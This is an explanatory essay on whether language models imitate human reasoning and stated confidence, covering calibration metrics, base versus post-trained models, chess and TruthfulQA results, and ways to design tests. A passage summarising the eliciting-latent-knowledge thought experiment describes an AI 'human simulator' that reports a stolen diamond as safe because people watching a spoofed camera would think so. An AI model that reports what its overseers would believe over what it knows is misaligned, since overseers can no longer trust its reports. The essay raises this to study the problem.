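# Do language models imitate human reasoning and confidence, and how can the claim be tested?

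## What the claim says, and the ideas needed to test it

A language model is a computer program that learns to write from a very large body of text, most of it written by people. One view is that a model copies this text, so it reasons the way people reason in print and expresses confidence the way people do. This matters to anyone who relies on a model's answers. If a model says "90% sure" only because it copies how people talk, it also copies whatever faults people have in judging their own certainty, and the phrase may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

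A November 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, raised a difficulty for this view. The blogger dynomight (2023) had found, in *Are language models good at making predictions?*, that OpenAI's model GPT-4 was overconfident about future events. A commenter, Tao Lin, replied that chat models do badly at this but that "base models", which have had only the first stage of training, are sometimes perfectly calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance occur.

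Another commenter, Sune, could not see how that was possible. Suppose you describe a situation, have the model continue the story many times, and count how often the event happens. It would not be surprising if the результат matched reality well, as long as the stories in the training text end the way real events do. But a model that writes "70%" is only producing a likely next word. For that number to be right, the numbers people write down would have to be right, which Sune thought very unlikely. A third commenter, justinpombrio, added that if people always rounded their probabilities to the nearest 10%, a model that copied them would round too, which would limit how well calibrated it could be. The objection was that people are badly calibrated and a base model mimics them, so it was unclear where its calibration could come from.

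### Base models and post-training

The answer depends on how developers make a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes this process in stages. In the first, pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples. A language model's task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that did follow.

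The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. If a phrase is followed by "rain" 70 times in 100, the model's average penalty is lowest when it gives "rain" a probability of exactly 0.7. Pre-training therefore favours probabilities that match frequencies, but these are the frequencies of words in text. The model that results from this stage is called the base model.

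Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers may train it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), reward the answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or reward answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and code (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). None of these methods necessarily rewards the model for probabilities that match observed frequencies.

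The training stages overlap more than their names suggest. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published a family of models along with their training data. The base models first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and then on a further 100 billion selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The developers deliberately included instructions and "thinking traces", reasoning written out step by step before an answer, in that second batch. A base model of this kind has already trained on some of an assistant's tasks, and a tester who treats it as a plain record of how people write will misread the results.

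### Two numbers that are easy to confuse

A model asked for the chance of rain tomorrow may write "70%". This is its stated confidence, a probability or phrase of certainty that the model writes out as text. A token probability is the probability the model assigns to a token coming next. In this example, the model may have given the token "70" a probability of 0.2 and the token "60" a probability of 0.15. The 0.2 is how likely "70" is to be the next token, while the 70% is the stated chance of rain. Next-word training scores the 0.2 directly but does not check the 70% against the weather.

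Commenters on LessWrong cited evidence about token probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D on multiple-choice questions. In the base model, these probabilities generally matched how often the letter was correct, but post-training made the match much worse. On these questions, predicting the next letter in the text is close to predicting the correct answer, presumably because the letter printed after an exam question is usually the right one. Nobody had shown that GPT-4's written percentages matched its accuracy equally well.

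*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports both numbers for six open models, each in a base and a post-trained version. The models answered MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and were scored by expected calibration error, an average gap between confidence and accuracy for which 0 is perfect (the formula is below). The base models' token probabilities had errors between 0.04 and 0.10. When the same models wrote a percentage for each answer option, the errors were between 0.17 and 0.52. The post-trained models, in their normal chat format, had larger errors on both measures, with 0.11 to 0.42 for token probabilities and 0.41 to 0.71 for written percentages. The written test is severe because three of every four options are wrong, so a model that writes a high percentage for every option will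 have a large error. Even so, the test resolves part of the puzzle, since it shows that the written number in these base models does not match the frequency of correct answers, much as Sune would have expected.

Two questions remain: why the token probabilities match so well, and whether a written number can ever reflect more than human habit. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory about the first. On the second, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) found that the written confidence of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was visibly uncalibrated at first and began to improve once the prompt included 25 or more examples of arithmetic questions with suitable confidence levels.

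### Three things a probability can match

Take the question "What is the chance that, among 23 people, at least two share a birthday?" If birthdays fall evenly over the year, the answer is about 51%. Suppose that most people who have never met the problem guess 10%. Suppose also that a certain model, asked many times, gets the answer right in 80% of its attempts. (The 10% and the 80% are invented for the example.)

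A model's probability could match any one of three numbers and miss the other two. An answer of "10%" matches what people would say. An answer of "51%" matches what happens in the world, since about 51 of every 100 such groups contain a shared birthday. If the tester then asks how likely the model's answer is to be correct, the model should say "80%", which matches how often it is right.

The last two are separate targets, and a paper can test one while seeming to test the other. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) treat whether a proposed answer is correct as a question about the world, even if the model proposed the answer, and whether the model will be able to answer as a question about the model. They warn that a model trained on the second question might learn only how hard questions are in general, which can pass for self-knowledge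 wherever models and people find the same things hard. Lin and colleagues give a case where the two differed. GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7. A person can be nearly certain that the answer is 42, but GPT-3 would have been badly overconfident if it had borrowed that certainty.

### Reasoning and confidence, outputs and processes

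The claim that models imitate people covers both reasoning and confidence, and evidence for one does not settle the other. A model could solve problems in ways no person would and still describe its certainty in phrases taken from human writing.

Either part can also be a claim about outputs or about processes. OpenAI makes a claim about outputs when it notes that GPT-4 can fail at hard problems "the same way humans do", for instance by putting security holes into code. The stronger claim, about processes, is that the model's error arises the way a person's would. Someone who answers 10% to the birthday question may have thought of the chance that another guest shares their own birthday, and overlooked the 253 different pairs that 23 people form. A model might reach the same answer by a different process, writing 10% because low numbers tend to follow questions worded like that.

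A model and a person can also express the same confidence for different reasons. A model may write "90%" on exactly the questions where people would, but a person's 90% might rest on how readily the answer came to mind, while the model's might depend only on the topic and wording of the question. Good calibration does not show how a model arrives at its confidence either, because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

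Testing a claim about outputs requires people's answers to the same questions. Testing a claim about processes also requires other evidence, such as measurements inside the model or the effects of changing the question in ways that should affect one process but not the other.

### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for ten events, with these results.

| Forecast | Number of events | Number that happened | Observed frequency | Sum of squared errors |
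|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.84 |

A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p, a share p of the events given that forecast happen. This forecaster is calibrated at 50% but overconfident at both ends, because the 90% events happened less often than forecast and the 10% events happened more often.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

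Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is a forecast, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Each 90% forecast that came true adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and the one that failed adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so that row adds up to 0.84. The three rows total 2.18, and dividing by the 10 forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.218. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

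This score splits into three parts when forecasts with the same value are grouped together. Group k contains nₖ forecasts of value fₖ. The share of its events that happened is hₖ, and the share of all events that happened is h, here 0.5.

Calibration = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (fₖ − hₖ)²

Resolution = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (hₖ − h)²

Uncertainty = h × (1 − h)

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term measures how far the forecasts are from the observed frequencies, so smaller is better. In the example it is (4 × 0.15² + 2 × 0² + 4 × 0.15²) / 10 = 0.018. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones, so larger is better. Here it is (4 × 0.25² + 2 × 0² + 4 × 0.25²) / 10 = 0.05. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same for every forecaster who answers them. Here it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Calibration minus resolution plus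 uncertainty is 0.018 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.218, the score already found. The split is exact only when all forecasts within a group are equal.

Expected calibration error uses plain gaps in place of squared ones. The tester sorts the forecasts into bins and averages the distance between mean forecast and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its size:

Expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × |fₖ − hₖ|

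With one bin for each row of the table, this is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. The result depends heavily on the choice of bins. If all ten forecasts go into a single bin, the mean forecast and the observed frequency are both 50%, and the error falls to 0. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and count the confidence in every answer option, whereas Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of forecasts and count only the option the model rates highest. The error figures in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

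A forecaster can also be well calibrated but uninformative. Anyone who gave 50% to all ten events would have an expected calibration error of 0, because five of the ten happened, but their resolution would also be 0. Their calibration error would be better than that of the forecaster in the table, but their Brier score would be worse (0.25 against 0.218). In dynomight's example, one person predicts a fair coin's flips by always saying 50%, while another always says 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated. A test of whether a model's numbers follow the truth should therefore report resolution or the Brier score alongside the calibration error.

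Ten forecasts can illustrate the arithmetic, but they are far too few to judge a forecaster. Even if someone's 90% forecasts were exactly right, at least one of four independent events forecast at 90% would not happen about a third of the time.

### The three accounts

According to the imitation account, language models reproduce how people reason and express confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) says that a model has learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports work that gives this view some support. Adding phrases of certainty to a prompt greatly changed a model's accuracy, and strong expressions of certainty lowered it. This suggests that models treat such phrases as cues from their training text, but it does not show that models express the same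 confidence people would.

On the prediction account, a model's answers and probabilities follow what is true or likely, whether or not people would say the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives a reason to take this account seriously. Much text on the internet records results that no person could have guessed beforehand, such as experimental findings or a given day's news, so predicting that text well takes more than imitating a person.

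Under the memorisation account, the model does something less impressive. It recalls an answer from training or matches surface features of a familiar problem. Such recall can distort test results. OpenAI found that a minority of GPT-4's exam problems had appeared in its training data, so it scored each exam with and without them and reported the lower score. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, had accidentally been included in the training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its results.

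On the birthday question, the imitation account predicts an answer of 10%, while the other two both predict 51%, because the question uses the textbook group size of 23. If the group is raised to 30 people, the right answer becomes 71%. A model that calculates should give that answer, but one that has only memorized the famous version may still write 51%.

Real errors are often harder to attribute to one cause. OpenAI published a question that asks for the surname of an American rock singer named Elvis who is the son of an actor. The answer is Perkins, but GPT-4 chose Presley. Many people would have made the same mistake, so the error is consistent with imitation of human reasoning. But "Presley" also follows "Elvis" in a great deal of text, so a surface match explains the error equally well.

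More than one account can be true of the same model. In a single reply, a model might recall an exam answer, give its letter a token probability that matches how often such answers are right, and then write "95%" because people write that after answers they believe. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested post-trained models on hard ten-option questions, of which they answered 16% to 29% correctly. Their written confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities on the same questions. The gap between written confidence and token probability is large enough to show that the written number is not a readout of the token probability. It does not show whether the written number came from human writing or from post-training. Testing that would require knowing what people say when they face the same questions.

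## Does training on human text make a model an imitator?

The simplest argument for the imitation account is that people wrote the training text and training rewards a model for matching it, so the model should end up with human abilities and habits. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* described conversations with skilled Google engineers who thought that even enormous networks must stop at human-level intelligence, because the internet itself is at that level.

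*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* claims that models learn how people express confidence. This rests on the same idea, since a stated confidence is also text. The paper cites findings that models are systematically overconfident when asked in the usual ways, and that their self-assessments, even when informative, get worse on unfamiliar material. Developers can correct the stated confidence afterwards using known results, but the paper treats this as a repair from outside the model.

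The paper also makes a broader argument, that putting something into words discards information which no reader can get back. Its illustration is an experiment in which people described wines and others tried to match the descriptions to the wines. They often did little better than chance, and experienced tasters had the same trouble as novices. The mathematical version concerns a question with m possible answers. Suppose that someone who has read the description still has η bits of uncertainty about the answer, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Any model that sees only the description must then be wrong with at least this probability:

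P(error) ≥ (η − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

With 1,025 possible answers and 6 bits of remaining uncertainty, the bound is 5/10, so the model will be wrong at least half the time. The paper argues that larger models will not help because the formula does not include model size.

The bound is valid, but it does not support the claim about confidence. It limits how often a model can be right, and a model that is wrong half the time can still accurately report 50% confidence. The bound applies equally to a human reader of the same description. Text also often includes both a claim and its outcome, so it contains some information about how often confident people are right. All three authors have ties to the company Duo Dimensio and have worked on the alternative they recommend, training models directly on numerical records.

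### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In an April 2023 essay, Yudkowsky responds to the argument about ability. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and guessing the next word of every text on the internet. He then asks whether this task could require more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of those texts had.

Yudkowsky's first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. To write the line "8,633, 89, 97", a person picks two primes and multiplies them. Someone who predicts the line from left to right sees 8,633 first, and has to factor it to know that 89 comes next. With much larger primes, multiplication stays easy for a computer while factoring becomes extremely hard. Yudkowsky grants that a GPT model will not factor those larger products, but he argues that a predictor may need more ability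 than the author had.

The same holds for a page that prints a hash and then the original text. A hash function turns a text into a short string quickly, but recovering the text from the string is very hard. Ordinary writing has milder versions of this, such as reports of experiments and news that no one could have foreseen. An author may also have spent days on a passage that the model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed number of computing steps for each.

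Yudkowsky argues that predicting a person's mistake is harder than making it, because the predictor has to know the person well enough to tell which mistake they will make. He compares the predictor to an actress who reproduces the mistakes of the person she plays but need not be as error-prone herself. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPTs came to think as humans do in order to solve it.

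An actress playing a confused person says the same lines as someone who really is confused, which makes the imitation account hard to test. If a model writes "90%" where most people would, a tester can't tell from that number alone whether the model could have given a better one.

### Simulators and cameras

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* ends by denying that GPTs are simulators, a term from the pseudonymous writer janus. A commenter quoted janus's definition in reply. Janus uses the term for a model that has learned a rule for how text continues. Repeatedly applying the rule and adding the chosen token to the text can produce text that contains people who argue, plan and make mistakes. Janus compares the rule to the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks without resembling either.

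The commenter saw no real conflict with Yudkowsky, because "GPT" can mean two things. One is the network, a predictor that takes a text and returns probabilities for the next token. The other is the process of drawing one token after another from the network, which is a simulation. On this view, an overconfident reply belongs to a character produced by the prompt, and a different prompt might have produced a more careful one.

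Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, ask what a model trained on human text would have to represent. They compare the collection of training data to a camera. Events happen in the world, some leave traces on the internet, and developers gather, filter and tokenise part of what is there. To predict the resulting data, a model needs some knowledge of both the world and the collection process. They find it implausible that a capable model represents only the author of a text, because what people write depends on what is going on around them, as a match report depends on the match. They expect a model to represent the author's surroundings in some detail and distant matters only roughly, since each further detail improves the predictions by less.

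A perfect predictor can still mislead. In an example borrowed from earlier work, a camera films a diamond in a vault, and a thief might take the diamond and put a screen showing it in front of the lens. A model that predicts only the camera's picture gives the same forecast whether the diamond is there or not. Likewise, on a subject where people write with misplaced certainty, a perfect predictor of text would reproduce that certainty. A model can therefore be an excellent predictor in Yudkowsky's sense and still fail to fit the prediction account, which holds that its answers and probabilities follow what is true.

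Hubinger and colleagues similarly concluded that if a model of this kind reasons step by step, a user should trust the steps only after establishing that the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner. They were unsure whether this view of models as predictors still holds for models trained on human ratings.

### Objections to Yudkowsky's argument

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed that training on human text does not cap a model at human intelligence, but thought parts of Yudkowsky's argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* were wrong. The essay repeatedly describes what a model would need to do to predict text very well. Kulveit replied that this shows very little about what a particular model does. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and you cannot learn much about those people by imagining a mind that could succeed.

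A real network has limited capacity, and training directs it to wherever it improves predictions most. Kulveit applied this to human error. Predicting a random slip would take an enormous amount of capacity for almost no gain, so a model probably won't learn to do it. But some errors are systematic, and the simplest way to predict one is often to reproduce the process that causes it. This is a strong point in favour of the imitation account, because it means that training a model to predict can itself produce an imitator. For example, if people are regularly overconfident about some kind of question, a model might learn to reproduce the process behind their overconfidence.

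Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, illustrated the gap between a task's difficulty and a model's performance with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games isn't impressive, because it could do that by choosing moves at random.

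Kulveit also thought that the comparison with "being a human" was a type error, a comparison between things of different kinds. Predicting the activity of the light-sensitive cells in a human eye is, in the limit, as hard as predicting the internet. Comparing difficulty requires a specific task and level of performance. Even then there may be no ranking, since GPT-4 predicted text better than people can but could not do what people do. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and a person cannot, but this is little evidence of which is more intelligent.

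Yudkowsky replied that the essay was meant to rebut only the argument that a model trained to imitate human text cannot become smarter than the text. He agreed that the general comparison Kulveit had attacked was false, and said he had not meant to make it. Another commenter later restated the essay's claim in terms of incentives, saying that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he meant.

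*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is right that the training task is prediction, but this does not justify its title, which is about what the trained models are. A reviewer pointed this out in the discussion of the essay. Scott Alexander also separates the training task from the trained model in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He compares training to evolution, which selected people for reproduction, although someone working on a maths problem is not thinking about reproduction.

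Alexander's evidence from inside a model comes from Anthropic's study of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude tracks the number of characters already on the line as a position along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and it rotates the helix to compare one count with another. Nobody could have inferred that method from the training objective. Alexander also found researchers describing similarly odd geometry in the brain cells that track location, so the method's strangeness doesn't show that the model thinks unlike a person.

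### A chess model that beat its teachers

A commenter called titotal asked for concrete cases and proposed a future GPT trained on every human chess game but no computer games. titotal thought it would predict what a top player such as Magnus Carlsen would do, and that Stockfish, a program designed to win at chess, would beat it easily. Tom Shlomi replied that the order of the text matters. If the transcripts named the winner before the moves, a user could begin a transcript with "white wins", and a good enough predictor might then play better than any human.

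Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ran a more modest experiment along these lines. They took about a billion human chess games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023, and trained three models only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models were small, with 50 million weights, and learned to predict the next character of a game's written record. They never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

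To measure playing strength, the researchers had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, 100 at each of three difficulty settings. They had rated those settings on Lichess against programs that imitate human players. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above the rating of any player whose games they had learned from. The model with a limit of 1500 did not exceed its limit.

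The gain appeared only when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely options. If the model gives option i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature τ it chooses that option with probability

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely option.

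Take an invented position in which 40% of players find the best move. In one version, the other 60% spread evenly over six different bad moves. In another, they all make the same bad move. A model that has learned these frequencies will find the best move this often:

| Temperature | Errors spread over six moves | Everyone errs the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

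Low temperature works like a majority vote. It removes mistakes on which people differ and strengthens any mistake that most of them share.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, a model sampled at a temperature of 1 cannot outperform the best player it learned from. They assume that every player is equally likely to have supplied any given move. The model then learns the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

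Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the model with a limit of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move more often, 30% of the time instead of 23%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a decisive moment, and that they blunder in different ways.

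The researchers suspect that the third model failed because stronger players choose more similar moves, so a vote among them corrects fewer mistakes. In common positions, the variety of moves did fall as the rating limit rose. The researchers could not check most middlegame positions because nearly all of them occurred only once.

*Mixture of Masters* (2026) reviews how researchers measure the strength of chess language models and treats rated games against people as the best method. It warns that ratings from the more common method, games against programs, are not fairly comparable with Lichess ratings, so the exact gap in strength between these models and the people whose games they learned from is uncertain. The effect of temperature does not depend on that comparison, because it appears when the same model plays at different temperatures under otherwise identical conditions.

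### From averaging errors to combining knowledge

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies two ways, besides majority voting, that a model can outperform the experts that produced its training text. The researchers gave each simulated expert part of a large set of connected facts about fictional people and places, generated paragraphs from each expert, and trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on the results. They invented the facts so that they could not have appeared in GPT-2's earlier training data.

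Voting worked well when the experts made independent errors. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at the lowest temperature. But the researchers note that non-experts often share misconceptions, which voting cannot remove.

A model can still do better than every teacher if people write mostly about what they know. For example, if a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, either would score 60% on a test with equal numbers of medical and legal questions. If the doctor writes 90% of the medical text and the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text, with the other writing the rest, a model that reproduces the text at a temperature of 1 will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time. This is consistent with the earlier proof, which assumed that each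 writer was equally likely to have supplied each answer. In the experiment, the model's accuracy was high even when each expert knew a small fraction of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

A model may also be able to answer questions that none of the experts it learned from could, which Abreu and colleagues call skill generalisation. For example, one expert might know who a person's employer is and another might know where that employer is based. A model that learns both facts, and how to combine facts of this kind, could say where the person's employer is based even if no expert could. This goes beyond picking the most common or best-informed answer, although the model still depends on what the experts wrote.

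These experiments show that a model trained on human text can exceed the people who wrote it, but they show much less about how a model thinks. In a vote, the winning answer is still one that people commonly give, so high scores are compatible with imitation. Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of new abstract reasoning, only the removal of errors. The chess models had to do more than recall games, since most positions after about the fifteenth move were new. In those positions, they may have generalised from human play or used some other method to find good moves, and ratings cannot show which.

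Most writers may also be overconfident. If they say "90%" about claims that are true 70% of the time, a model that picks the most common number will write "90%" too, however many writers it has learned from.

### Rewards for correct answers

Besides next-word training, models can be trained with rewards for answers that a program can check. These rewards do not depend on whether a person would have written the same solution, so if an unusual method succeeds more often, training will favour it.

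*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) examines this in a simple task, where the model has to say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing any digit changes the answer, so seeing only part of the string doesn't help. Most of the training examples give the answer immediately, and a few work through it in steps. When the worked examples are rare, next-word training alone needs an extreme amount of data or computation to learn the task. Adding rewards for correct answers makes it learnable, and the model's responses become longer as it learns. The paper proves that, for a simplified kind of model, next-word training followed by these rewards is efficient as long as the share of worked examples is not exponentially small in the length of the string.

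The useful steps in this case were already in the training text, and the rewards made the model use them more. Reward training can therefore move a model away from typical human behaviour while it still relies on steps that people wrote down. It can also favour methods that no one wrote down, and we cannot tell from the final score which has happened. Rewarding correct answers also does not teach a model to state its confidence accurately, although some researchers have trained forecasting models on the outcomes of events.

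### What is left for experiments

In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *via* predicting what a person would say. In the first case, the model works something out by its own means and uses the result to predict the text. In the second, it writes down steps that a person might take, and the steps lead to a correct conclusion for the same reason they would for a person.

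Christiano suggested comparing a model's forecasts when it predicts the outcome of a news story directly with its forecasts when it predicts a person thinking through the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. He expected each method to be better in some respects, because models also have unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack. The comparison needs a control, since writing more text gives a model more computation whether or not the text resembles human reasoning.

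Kulveit likewise expected a mixture of methods that models found for themselves and methods they picked up from human writing. Christiano thought that a model near the theoretical limit of prediction would have almost no use for human steps, but that AI would transform the world long before it came near that limit. Until then, he wrote, the question would remain empirical.

The training objective determines even less about confidence. In one theory, training for accurate token probabilities produces a form of calibration, but a written "90%" in the training text may come from a weather forecast, a doctor's estimate or a boast. Which of these a model's number resembles depends on the prompt, what the network learned and any later training.

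## Choosing questions on which the accounts disagree

Most tests of a model's confidence cannot distinguish between the three accounts, because questions that are hard for people tend to be hard for models too. On a quiz that runs from easy questions to obscure ones, a model that copies human confidence will have high confidence on the easy questions and low confidence on the obscure ones. A model whose confidence follows its own accuracy will do the same, since it also gets more of the easy questions right. Both could be fairly well calibrated.

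dynomight met a version of this shared-difficulty problem. GPT-4's forecasts had better Brier scores on politics than on science, but the science questions might simply have been harder. The difference remained after dynomight allowed for the uncertainty term of the Brier score. That term depends only on how often the events happened, though, and a commenter called LeBleu noted that the analysis did not show which questions had seemed uncertain to users of Manifold, the prediction market they came from. Finding that out takes human forecasts on the same questions.

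### When people grade the answers

Human graders who share a misconception will mark it as correct, so a model can earn a high score by saying what people believe.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with the example of a diamond kept in a vault. One part of an AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the "reporter", answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers train the reporter on answers written by people who watch the videos.

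Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms. For example, if the system tracks what is at every point in space, the reporter would look up the diamond's position and answer "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag". A human simulator answers with what it predicts a person would conclude from the video. If a thief has taken the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

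The two reporters give identical answers whenever people can tell what happened, so training on those cases cannot distinguish between them. If those people make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes. The report is a thought experiment about how a training method could fail, and it gives no evidence that any existing model is a human simulator.

To test the imitation account, a tester needs questions that people would get wrong and whose answers the tester can learn in some other way. Christiano and colleagues worried about cases where nobody can learn the answer. Testing the imitation account is easier because the tester can check the answers of a panel of ordinary people against a reference book.

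### Writing down the predictions

A tester can find such questions in four steps:

1. Write down what each account predicts for each kind of question, including the confidence it predicts.
2. Keep the kinds of question for which the predictions differ.
3. Fix the wording, the number of questions, the scoring and the analysis before seeing any results.
4. Put the same questions to people and to the model, with the same confidence scale.

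The table gives the predictions for six kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Imitation account | Prediction account | Memorisation account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard for people and the model | Confidence falls as difficulty rises | The same | The same, if easy questions are also the familiar ones |
| Common misconceptions | The popular error, stated as firmly as people state it | The true answer | Whichever answer most often follows that wording |
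| Obscure facts the model usually gets right | Low confidence | High confidence | High confidence if the wording is familiar |
| Tasks easy for people but hard for the model | High confidence | Low confidence | High confidence if the task looks familiar |
| A famous problem with one detail changed | The answer people give to the new version | The right answer to the new version | The answer to the old version |
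| Events after the training cutoff | People's forecasts | Probabilities that match how often the events happen | No answer to recall, so a guess from similar past events |

Only the questions in the first row cannot separate imitation from prediction, but they make up most of an ordinary quiz. Questions in the misconceptions row separate those two accounts but may not separate imitation from memorisation, because a popular error also appears often in text. Separating imitation from memorisation requires altered versions of known problems.

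### Common misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They wanted to isolate "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are likely in the training text, such as "seven years of bad luck". GPT-3 gave a different kind of false answer when asked for 1241 × 123. It wrote 14812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. A model that predicts text better should make fewer multiplication errors but give more imitative falsehoods.

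The results fitted this idea. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. For example, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered the mirror question with "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless, while the largest repeated the superstition.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the questions' style was confusing the larger models. They changed one to three words in each question, which kept its form but turned it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on these versions. They also paraphrased the original questions, which barely changed the scores. Both results are evidence against the idea that the models were reacting to particular wording, and other testers can reuse the two checks.

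TruthfulQA has two weaknesses as a test of the imitation account. First, its human score came from one participant with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question. That score measures what a careful person can find out, while the imitation account is about what people say without looking anything up. Second, Lin and colleagues tested an initial set of questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. This filter produced 437 of the 817 questions, so GPT-3's score understates how well it handled misconceptions in general.

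Models have improved a great deal on the test since 2021. Among recent models, larger ones tend to do better, even before post-training. In 2025 the test's creators released a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models come close to the human baseline on this version. These scores suggest that today's models have largely stopped repeating the misconceptions in the test, but models can also get high scores in other ways.

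Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including their length and the number of negations. Without access to the questions, it distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. Without the count of negations, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. They then removed the most revealing pairs, leaving 476 of 790, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%. They acknowledge that "no" is often the right reply to a misconception, so some of this pattern comes from the subject matter.

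Models may also have trained on the questions. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence of such contamination in TruthfulQA, and the cleaned version would have the same problem because it uses the original questions. Someone running this test now should write new questions about misconceptions, ask for free-text answers, and survey people who cannot look anything up.

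### Three ways to read confidence

The tester also has to decide how to measure the model's confidence. One option is token probability. The probability of a multi-token answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" have different probabilities although they mean the same thing. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) deals with this by grouping answers that share a meaning, and it keeps a separate total for the probability of text outside every group.

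Another option is to ask the question repeatedly and count the answers. If 14 of 20 replies name Canberra in some form, the sampled-answer confidence is 70%. The tester can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

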